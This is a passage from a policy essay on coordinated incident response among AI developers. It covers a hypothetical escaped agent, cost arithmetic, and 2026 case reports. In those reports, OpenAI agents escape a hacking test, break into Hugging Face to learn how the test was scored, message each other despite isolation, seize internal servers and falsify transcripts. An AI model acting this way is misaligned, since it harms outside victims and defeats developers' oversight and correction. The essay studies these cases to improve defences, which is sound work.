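If A contains the incident by shutting down the agent and wiping the machine, it may lose the only record of how the agent got out. The agencies recommend keeping whatever the investigation needs of the model's weights, its intermediate versions from training, the test environment, the logs, and the actions that the controls rejected. The logs should be timestamped and resist tampering. Preserving evidence matters more than it would with ordinary software because, as ExecutiveGov notes, an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened.

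Keeping all this data conflicts with other promises. Companies delete customer data on a schedule, partly because privacy rules require it. National Law Review advises them to reconcile retention with deletion before an incident. In a joint response, the shortest retention period among the members limits how far back they can all investigate. If B deletes the account's records after 30 days and A discovers the escape on day 40, B's records are already gone. Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, Parnes notes, so a month of logs would be too little.

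The agencies want humans to verify the investigation's key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them. This is sensible, since a model that has just escaped is not a reliable source on its own escape. But A can only get a capable model from another family from a competitor, and using it would mean giving B or C its internal logs. A shared institution could run the check in its own secure environment. It could also bring in an outside evaluator before A settles on its version of events. A has the fastest access to the evidence and the most to lose from what it shows, so its preliminary report should separate observations from guesses and record any disagreement among the investigators.

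The engineers can establish whether the agent could spread and how well a shutdown would work. Someone accountable has to decide whether B should turn away thousands of customers to prevent the spread, because that depends on how much disruption is acceptable. In a joint procedure, that person would ideally not be whichever engineer is on the call.

The October practices don't mention legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to preserve it. That is good advice for A alone, but sharing a privileged report with B and C could weaken the protection, so A's lawyers would want to share less. The members could agree to give everyone a separate factual record that contains timelines and technical traces but no legal analysis.

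Before A restarts anything, it should rebuild from versions it knows are clean, fix the weaknesses the agent used, and test its monitors and off switches. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. This is also the most useful step for B and C, which could run a version of the same replay against their own controls. If the incident happened during training, the agencies warn that simply training the model on its failure might reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

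Publication comes last in the list of practices but should start early. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Customers will notice that a service has stopped, and by the third day they will be guessing why. B can tell them that it has restricted access, who is investigating and when the next update will come. It should withhold the wording that defeats the safeguards until C has fixed its models, and someone has to decide when they are fixed.

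The table puts the steps together for a joint response. The entries on permissions and shared staff go beyond the October practices.

| Step | Who acts | Access they need | What to sign or staff beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring staff at each developer | Their own logs, plus decoy lists and account signals from other members | Data-sharing terms, and someone on shift to compare signals |
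| Notice | Whoever sees the problem first, then the shared duty officer | A contact at every member who answers at night, and a way to reach outside victims | Contact lists, confidentiality terms, permission to pass on account details |
| Triage | The duty officer and one engineer from each company | A summary of what each company has observed | One severity scale, and a rule for who leads |
| Containment | A stops the agent, B and C restrict accounts, the payroll company locks its servers | Control of their own systems and enough detail to find the agent there | Named people who may suspend a service, and automatic shutdown rules |
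| Preservation | Whoever holds the records | Storage that the agent cannot alter | Retention periods and a common log format |
| Investigation | A's engineers and an outside evaluator | Transcripts, B's account records and a secured copy of the model | The evaluator's contract, and terms on privileged material |
| Recovery | A's leadership, after B and the payroll company have commented | A test environment for replaying the incident | Conditions for a restart |
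| Publication | Each company for its own customers, the institution for the joint account | Findings that are safe to release | Draft statements, and a rule for holding back exploits |

Most of the last column consists of contracts, lists and a duty rota, and very little of it involves unusual technology. The contracts, however, would give rival developers some say over each other's services.

### What should set off the response

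An on-call team needs to know which events warrant a response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a flowchart for this decision from eight criteria, drawn from AI regulation and from rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. They then applied it to ten AI incidents, checking whether the flowchart would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details of the incidents, such as the number of countries affected, to find where the result changed.

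An incident could end in one of three ways. "Escalate" meant that it needed international coordination, "alert" that it called for sharing information or lending help, and "discard" that no international response was necessary. The results were as follows:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok model produced sexual deepfakes on a mass scale | Escalate |
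| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written articles | Escalate |
| A network of websites seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
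| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The chart worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage case. The coding agent, the closest of the ten cases to A's escaped agent, reached only an alert. One of the chart's criteria escalates any loss of developer control immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, but nobody had identified the coding agent's operator or the model behind it. That would make a loss of developer control hard to establish, though Gomez and colleagues do not give this as the reason for the lower grade.

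Data from several providers matters most for the fourth criterion, pattern detection, which groups incidents that share a root cause within a set period so that many small events can count as one large one. Four of the five escalations relied on this criterion, all except the espionage case. Gomez and colleagues had the public record of each incident, whereas a duty officer at B would see only what happened at B. They conclude that pattern-based triggers can't operate without visibility across providers, however well the thresholds are worded, and they think suitably anonymised data-sharing could supply it. They don't list particular triggers that failed in the test for lack of such data.

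The study concludes, however, that even perfect visibility across developers would not have revealed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered. Pooling is more likely to expose the escaped agent, because the odd traffic at A and the suspicious account at B are both in developers' own records.

An information sharing and analysis center could hold the pooled data. Banks and utilities already use this type of industry body for cyber threats. Members send reports to analysts who work for all of them, so rivals don't need to read each other's raw logs. This would provide the data that the pattern trigger needs. The center would not close B's account, so its analysts would still need to contact someone who could.

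The scores are less certain than the table suggests. Escalation on severity requires level 4 out of 5. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and both qualified for escalation only when the authors assessed the incidents as a group. The authors acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently and that the sample is small.

Their criticism of existing law is sounder. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. As Gomez and colleagues read SB 53, stolen model weights must be reported only after they have led to death, injury or property damage. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires notice of even a single case of smallpox. A shared institution could copy that rule for a short list of events, such as an agent operating outside its sandbox or a copy of a model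 running on unknown servers.

The deadlines in proposed reporting rules are too long for B, which needs its call within minutes. A national-security incident regime proposed in 2025 would give developers 24 hours to notify the government, and a US Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Those periods may be reasonable for a formal report.

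### What a late start costs

The argument for standing capacity is that delay increases harm. Simple arithmetic shows how much the strength of this argument depends on how the harm develops over time. All figures here are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a team that already has its staff and permissions acts six hours after an incident begins. A team that has to find people, sign confidentiality agreements and wait for lawyers acts two days later, at hour 54. If harm doubles every 12 hours, it doubles four times in those 48 hours, so the late team faces 16 times as much harm. If harm grows steadily from zero, the late team faces 9 times as much (54 divided by 6).

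| How harm grows | Harm at hour 54, compared with hour 6 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 hours | 256 times |
| Doubles every 12 hours | 16 times |
| Grows steadily from zero | 9 times |
| Doubles every 24 hours | 4 times |
| All occurs in the first hour | The same |

Research by the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, MeriTalk reports. If A's agent takes the payroll records in eight minutes, a team arriving at hour 6 can't help the people in those records any more than a team arriving at hour 54 could. Only automatic controls could have helped them. Participants at NIST's workshop likewise warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A standing team is useful after the first theft, when the agent moves to a second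 company, finds C's models or copies itself.

Slow detection can also remove most of the benefit of a faster response. If harm grows steadily and nobody notices for 72 days, acting 54 hours after discovery rather than six adds less than 3% to the total harm. In that case, money for a response desk would do more good if spent on monitoring.

A standing team also loses much of its advantage if it lacks the authority to act. Suppose the team is ready at hour 6 but has to wait a day for B's lawyers to approve the suspension. It acts at hour 30, and with harm doubling every 12 hours, the harm by then is four times what it was at hour 6.

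The break-even sum is simpler. If a team costs $50 million a year and there is a 20% chance each year of an incident that needs a joint response, the members pay on average $250 million per incident. The team is worth having if it saves more than that each time. The result is very sensitive to the probability:

| Yearly chance of a joint incident | Saving per incident needed to cover $50 million a year |
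|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million |
| 20% | $250 million |
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 2% | $2.5 billion |

These figures are savings, which are smaller than the total harm. In the 12-hour case, the early team prevents fifteen-sixteenths of the damage, so an incident that would have cost about $267 million without the team would produce the required savings. If the team succeeds only half the time, the incident would have to be twice as large.

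The sum also combines everyone's savings, although the developers would pay for the team and much of the benefit would go to the payroll company and its employees. If the developers eventually bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the team would have to save a total of $1.25 billion per incident for them to recover its cost. So a team can be worth funding for society as a whole and still lose money for its members. This seems to me the most awkward feature of an industry-funded design, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

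### The case for starting small

Supporters of a lean start can accept this arithmetic and still object. Their simplest objection is that, at a 2% yearly chance of a joint incident, the developers would probably do more good by spending the $50 million a year on better sandboxes, which also prevent incidents that never spread beyond one company.

The design studies also raise concerns about legitimacy. Nobody outside the industry chose the three companies behind the planned standards authority, and a new body that could suspend customers' accounts would use that power before it had earned much trust. A secretariat that had spent two years circulating useful warnings would be better placed to ask for more power.

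Mission creep is another risk. A team with access to several developers' records and few emergencies to handle will find other uses for that access. It might start with escaped agents, move on to ordinary fraud and eventually examine customers whom a government dislikes. The members' lawyers will foresee this and may refuse access altogether, which would leave the ambitious design with less access than the modest one.

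A central desk is also a single point of failure. It would hold emergency contacts, decoy lists and descriptions of flaws that several developers had yet to fix, which would make it an especially attractive target for a hacker or an escaped agent. Members might also cut back their own teams because they expected the desk to handle incidents. Good engineers don't want a job that is mostly waiting, so the best of them might leave before the first serious incident.

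The worry about idle staff is the weakest of these. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. He says about half reached an outside party, which works out to about one every eight days. Most would not have needed several developers to act together, but a duty team could have helped to trace them, warned the other companies and practised on them. If such incidents become rare, the members can shrink the team.

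The risk that the desk becomes a single point of failure is mostly a reason to design it carefully. Developers can keep their own logs, and the duty officer can have the right to request an action without the technical means to carry it out. Each company should keep the power to stop its own models when the desk is unreachable. Even a small secretariat needs much of the same protection if it circulates unpatched jailbreaks.

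Concerns about legitimacy and mission creep are harder to address. The founders could limit the team to a short list of triggers, make its access expire when an incident closes, and publish a record of each use. Those limits would help, but the companies that wrote them could also loosen them, and outsiders would partly have to trust the team to show restraint.

The argument for full standing capacity also has a weakness, because it compares a well-prepared team with a body that has prepared nothing. A lean body could sign the permissions in advance and borrow engineers from its members when needed. In another illustrative case, this lets it start responding at hour 18. If harm doubles every 12 hours, the lean body then faces twice as much harm as the standing team, and the unprepared body faces 16 times as much. If harm grows steadily, the lean body faces three times as much as the standing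 team and the unprepared body nine times. On these numbers, signing the terms in advance brings most of the benefit.

However, a lean body that relies on volunteers may be short of them in the incidents where it needs them most. In the example, A's best engineers are busy with A's own emergency, and B's are checking whether other accounts are affected. C could spare people but has the least reason to think the problem is urgent.

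A small paid desk would partly solve this. A round-the-clock seat costs about $5 million a year, so two would cost about $10 million. At a 20% yearly chance of a joint incident, the desk would break even if it saved $50 million per incident. Two people on duty could compare signals, call the right engineers and declare that a trigger had occurred, but they could not investigate an escaped agent. They would also still need the signed permissions, which may be what members are least willing to give.

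### Exercises and the limits of paper

Rehearsal is the obvious way to test these designs, and in its November alert CISA told organisations to exercise their response plans regularly. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour is enough to find out whether participants know who may switch the system off, but not whether three companies could coordinate for two days.

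After its May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, NIST announced plans for a standing community on AI incidents that could hold tabletop exercises, MeriTalk reports. NIST also plans to adapt its core response guidance, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. No frontier developers appear to have published the results of a joint exercise, so the 48-hour delay used in the arithmetic, and the guess that signed terms would cut it to 12 hours, are not based on measurements.

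An informative exercise would start without warning, at night, with each company seeing only its own part of the incident. Observers would time how long A took to reach B, how long B took to find the account, and how long B's lawyers took to approve its suspension. They could then repeat the exercise with the permissions signed in advance and measure the time saved. If most of the delay disappeared, the case for the lean design would be much stronger. If the companies still had to wait for engineers, the members would have a reason to hire some.

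Even a good exercise does not reproduce the financial risk of a real incident. B's managers know that suspending a service in a drill will not send customers to a competitor, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what they would do if customers might leave. A walkthrough or a drill also cannot establish how often joint incidents will happen, how fast the harm will grow, or whether an agent will react to the attempt to contain it.

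## Case reports from the AI incidents of 2026

Real incidents provide some of the timings that no exercise has yet measured. Several times in 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, and everyone affected had to respond without a joint team. The fullest records are of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents carried out both.

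### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find out how to cheat on the test. The break-in lasted from Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice it.

Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems without knowing where it came from. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the hole, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company brought in outside forensic specialists, told law enforcement and published its account on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not that the agent had escaped from a developer's own test. It thought the agent ran either on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or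 on a freely downloadable model without any.

The investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The example of developers A, B and C leaves out this obstacle. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model which it ran on its own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI later gave the company access to its programme for vetted defenders. A shared duty officer could arrange such access on the first night by vouching for the victim to every member. This is probably the easiest useful service for a shared institution to offer, since it would not require access to anyone's logs.

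On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Agents had taken control of some of the infrastructure there, but nobody yet connected this with the break-in at Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the third company. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the break-in, and it told the public on 21 July.

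The attribution came four days after the victim's disclosure, but the two companies took less than a day to find the match once they compared their evidence. This is the best real example of what joint monitoring is supposed to do. It is unclear when Hugging Face first came across the server name. If it already had the name on 17 July, the customer enquiry that day could have settled the attribution if the companies had compared technical traces.

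### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI took that server offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

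OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that responders had noticed the agents' messages in June, but that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes the same view in its title.

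A joint team would not necessarily have done better. Even within one company, the information did not reach the people who needed it, and a joint team would have been further removed from it. On 27 June, the team could have helped only if the on-call engineer, who thought the run could continue, had decided to contact it. A rule requiring contact whenever an agent was found outside its sandbox would have removed that decision, and it would have applied as early as May.

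Once OpenAI knew, it took some steps quickly but needed nine days to shut down the family of models involved, even though it owned every copy. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found one more saved version from the family and shut that down too. Several companies trying to stop their models together would presumably find forgotten copies as well.

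The incident also involved outside parties other than Hugging Face. In the July updates to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, plus a few more in other tests, and that it was still notifying the owners. JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited inside OpenAI, had heard about one flaw on 6 July, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions work with Hugging Face and JFrog but no contact with any rival developer.

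### The terms for outside investigators

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account of what the agents did. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the attribution. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, but the researchers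 could state whether it had removed anything important. They reported that it had not, except where they said otherwise.

Their access was generous in some respects. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents exchanged messages. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for whatever they needed.

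Outside researchers added a lot to the first public account and corrected its explanation of the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. In July OpenAI had written that the agents were after the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) repeated this the following week. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A shared response team would have relied on OpenAI's explanation for more than a month.

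The investigation's greatest weakness is its narrow scope. OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers say the period formally started on 26 June, but virtually all of their data came from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. So nearly everything known about the missed warnings and the response after 19 July comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

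The researchers had so much data that they had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that the original agents had made as experiments. Using a model from another family, as the federal agencies advised in October, would at least have kept a model involved in the attack from helping to investigate it.

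Opinions differ on how good a precedent this was. Wijk and colleagues called it excellent. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself has called for investigations that go further than this one by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

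The terms were reasonable for two organisations that had to negotiate access while the company was still dealing with the incident. They would be poor for a permanent arrangement, because the company under investigation set the dates and excluded its own response. Developers could agree on standard questions and access before the next incident. They could also host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. An embedded evaluator might have seen the messages in May, though OpenAI's own staff saw them and it made little difference.

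### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one government agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and copied non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

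Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed through emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, or 84 counting from the Californian date.

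The email went to an address that the public uses to report security flaws. Nobody opened it until the daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. After the weekend, the agency's security staff began to check whether the flaw was real and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

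The Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days before telling the agency. The news took another nine days to pass through the Australian government.

Each of these delays would need a different remedy. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened the 54 days. A deadline for notice would have cut most of the 29. A list of government contacts who answer at night, which a small secretariat could keep, would have cut most of the nine. A containment team could not have done much, because the agent had finished long before OpenAI looked and all that remained was to repair the portal.

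OpenAI's choice of channel also shaped the response. In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and said that one of its models had used the flaw. Services Australia handled the email like any other bug report. If it had opened by saying that a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system, it might have reached senior officials that morning.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the formal notice. That meeting was a better opportunity to disclose the breach, and OpenAI's security team had known about it for weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

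The delay was itself risky because the portal still had the flaw. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later claimed that the average time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. It is unclear what that average covers, but if it is even roughly right, 29 days was a very long time for the agency not to know about a flaw that an AI agent had already found.

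In a later case in New South Wales, OpenAI told the state government about another improper access within 48 hours, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, testified in October. He said the company now watched its models in real time during tests and received an alarm if they used the internet in unexpected ways, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Kwon had an obvious interest in showing improvement, and it is not clear whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery. Still, the case is fairly strong evidence for the lean side of the argument, because one company cut its notice from months to days by improving its own monitoring, without a shared institution.

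### The hearing, the Rapid Review and the proposed law

Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). At a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney in October, Kwon said the company's response had not been good enough. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that month that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell anyone.

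The government ordered a Rapid Review in September, and on 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The findings remain secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The prime minister's department led the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had left the email unread. So the Australian government, like OpenAI, investigated its own response, and outsiders know about the nine days largely because a senator asked for the correspondence.

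The third recommendation is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering both hacking by agents and other misaligned behaviour. The fourth is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and flaws. The review also recommended considering changes to criminal law, such as an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics does not expect OpenAI to face consequences.

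The government announced a new law on the same day. A new regulator would enforce it with help from Australia's AI Safety Institute. Besides notifying the government of incidents, companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement omits legal protection for companies that report, even though the government accepted the recommendation to explore it. Without that protection, a company facing a new criminal offence will consult its lawyers before it contacts anyone else.

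In September a junior minister hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of the year, but by November the plan was to do so in 2027. If the law works, it will mostly shorten the time between a company learning of an incident and reporting it. It might also speed up detection if the regulator treats real-time monitoring as one of the required controls.

None of the announced duties requires a developer to warn other developers or help contain an incident. The review did recommend better information sharing about AI incidents, which could become a warning system if the government passed reports on to other developers.

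### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, Infobae reports. The timing suggests that this search also found the three breaches. If so, Anthropic was prompted to look by a public announcement, which a company makes only when it is ready to talk to the press. In May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and a private message then might have led Anthropic to check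 its own tests two months sooner.

Meta and Google also had breaches during evaluations, and both cases involved Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models. A contractor that works for several frontier developers is well placed to notice when two of them have the same problem, but its contracts probably prevent it from telling one client about another's incident. A shared institution could get its members to change such terms. The companies' use of the same contractor is not evidence that either warned the other, or that the two breaches had the same cause.

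Anadolu attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured tests, whereas in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw that nobody had known about. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said the incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, were unrelated to that attack. The cause of an incident affects who needs a warning. A configuration error in one company's own test may concern nobody else, but an error in a test that a contractor supplies to several developers concerns all of them.

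The UK institute also runs planned tests. OpenAI cites the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step hacking operations. Testers know how many runs they started, so they can calculate how often an agent behaves in a given way, which disclosed break-ins alone don't allow. But because the testers are already watching, their runs cannot show how long a developer would take to notice an escape or tell a victim.

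### The dates side by side

The table gives the Medicare dates in Australian time. A dash marks a date that the named accounts do not give.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Notice to other developers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July | By Hugging Face: by 16 July. By OpenAI, to the EU: — | — | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
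| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, by the same email | — | By 24 September |
| OpenAI, New South Wales | — | — | Within 48 hours | Same as notice to victim | — | — |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | — | — | — | — | 30 July |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | Same as notice to victim | — | — |
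| Meta, test involving Irregular | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Google, test involving Irregular | — | — | — | — | — | — |

The column for notice to other developers is empty, but the companies may have warned each other all summer through the Frontier Model Forum, whose exchanges are confidential. The Forum could settle this by publishing how many of the year's incidents its members heard about privately before the public did.

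Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intruder itself. It is a technology company with its own AI detection tools, and it still had to improve its alerts afterwards so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre but learned of its break-in from OpenAI. Most organisations that an escaped agent might enter would probably also depend on the developer to notice.

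### Why the reporting laws missed these cases

Some places already had reporting laws when these incidents happened. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines why those laws did so little. The public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government testers, and disclosures by the developers and victims, which GovAI takes as a sign that mandatory reporting has important gaps.

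California's SB 53 requires developers to report only certain safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company's live systems was apparently not serious enough to require a report, which supports the criticism by Gomez, Harré and colleagues that such laws apply only after severe harm.

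The EU's rules did better, since OpenAI notified the European authorities about the attack. But GovAI points out that the rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A report to the EU therefore might not help the next developer whose agents try the same thing.

GovAI makes seven recommendations, several of which address what went wrong in July. It would extend reporting to near misses, which would arguably have covered the events of 27 June and 5 July. It would also include incidents during training, testing and internal use, where both of OpenAI's main cases began. GovAI wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent is responsible, which Hugging Face could not establish for four days after its disclosure. It would specify what data developers must keep and require independent investigation of sufficiently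 serious incidents and near misses. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests piloting safe harbours, which shield a company from some of the legal consequences of what it discloses. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with other companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with the severity of the incident. IRMI explains that a report under the New York law must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and that members of the public can also file reports. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore report an attack before anyone knew whose agent carried it out.

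If a 72-hour deadline had started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. Under New York's law, however, the report would go to an office in New York, which would then have to pass it on to Canberra.

A duty to report near misses would have achieved more in the Hugging Face case, at least in theory. If OpenAI had reported the compromised server on 5 July, an official would have had two days to question whether the tests should resume, and six days to act before the break-in at Hugging Face. This assumes that the official read the report promptly, understood it and had the power to object. GovAI's proposals would give investigators better material and other developers better warnings, but would not provide anyone to act during those six days. The definition of a near miss would also have to be narrow, since OpenAI's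 review alone covered billions of runs.

### What the cases leave out

These are only the incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. Parnes's count of roughly 30 disclosed accounts may partly reflect companies checking their logs after July. Developers that searched less thoroughly would have less to disclose and would look safer.

The gap is probably worst for the incidents that a shared institution is meant to catch. If two developers each saw half of an incident and nobody connected the halves, the records would show two minor anomalies, or nothing at all. The two halves of the Hugging Face attack went unconnected for about a day, from 19 to 20 July, while OpenAI had an alarm it could not explain and Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was.

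No case had a joint team, so nobody can compare outcomes with and without one. In the Hugging Face case, a desk comparing technical traces might have made the connection on 17 July instead of 20 July. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before 19 July, when the agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A desk that received the June alert might have prevented the whole attack, or its staff might have agreed with OpenAI's on-call engineers, who had seen the evidence and thought the run could continue.

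The cases provide even less evidence about coordinated shutdown. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's internal model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, although they could not rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI could stop both models on its own, and no rival had to deny a customer access.

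## Crises in other fields where the shared body had no response team

None of the AI incidents of 2026 required a shared institution to manage a crisis for weeks. Three older, better-documented crises required something similar: the spread of the Christchurch attack video in 2019, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In each case, companies or governments already had a shared body for that kind of problem, but it lacked much of what it needed to respond to an emergency.

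### The Christchurch video

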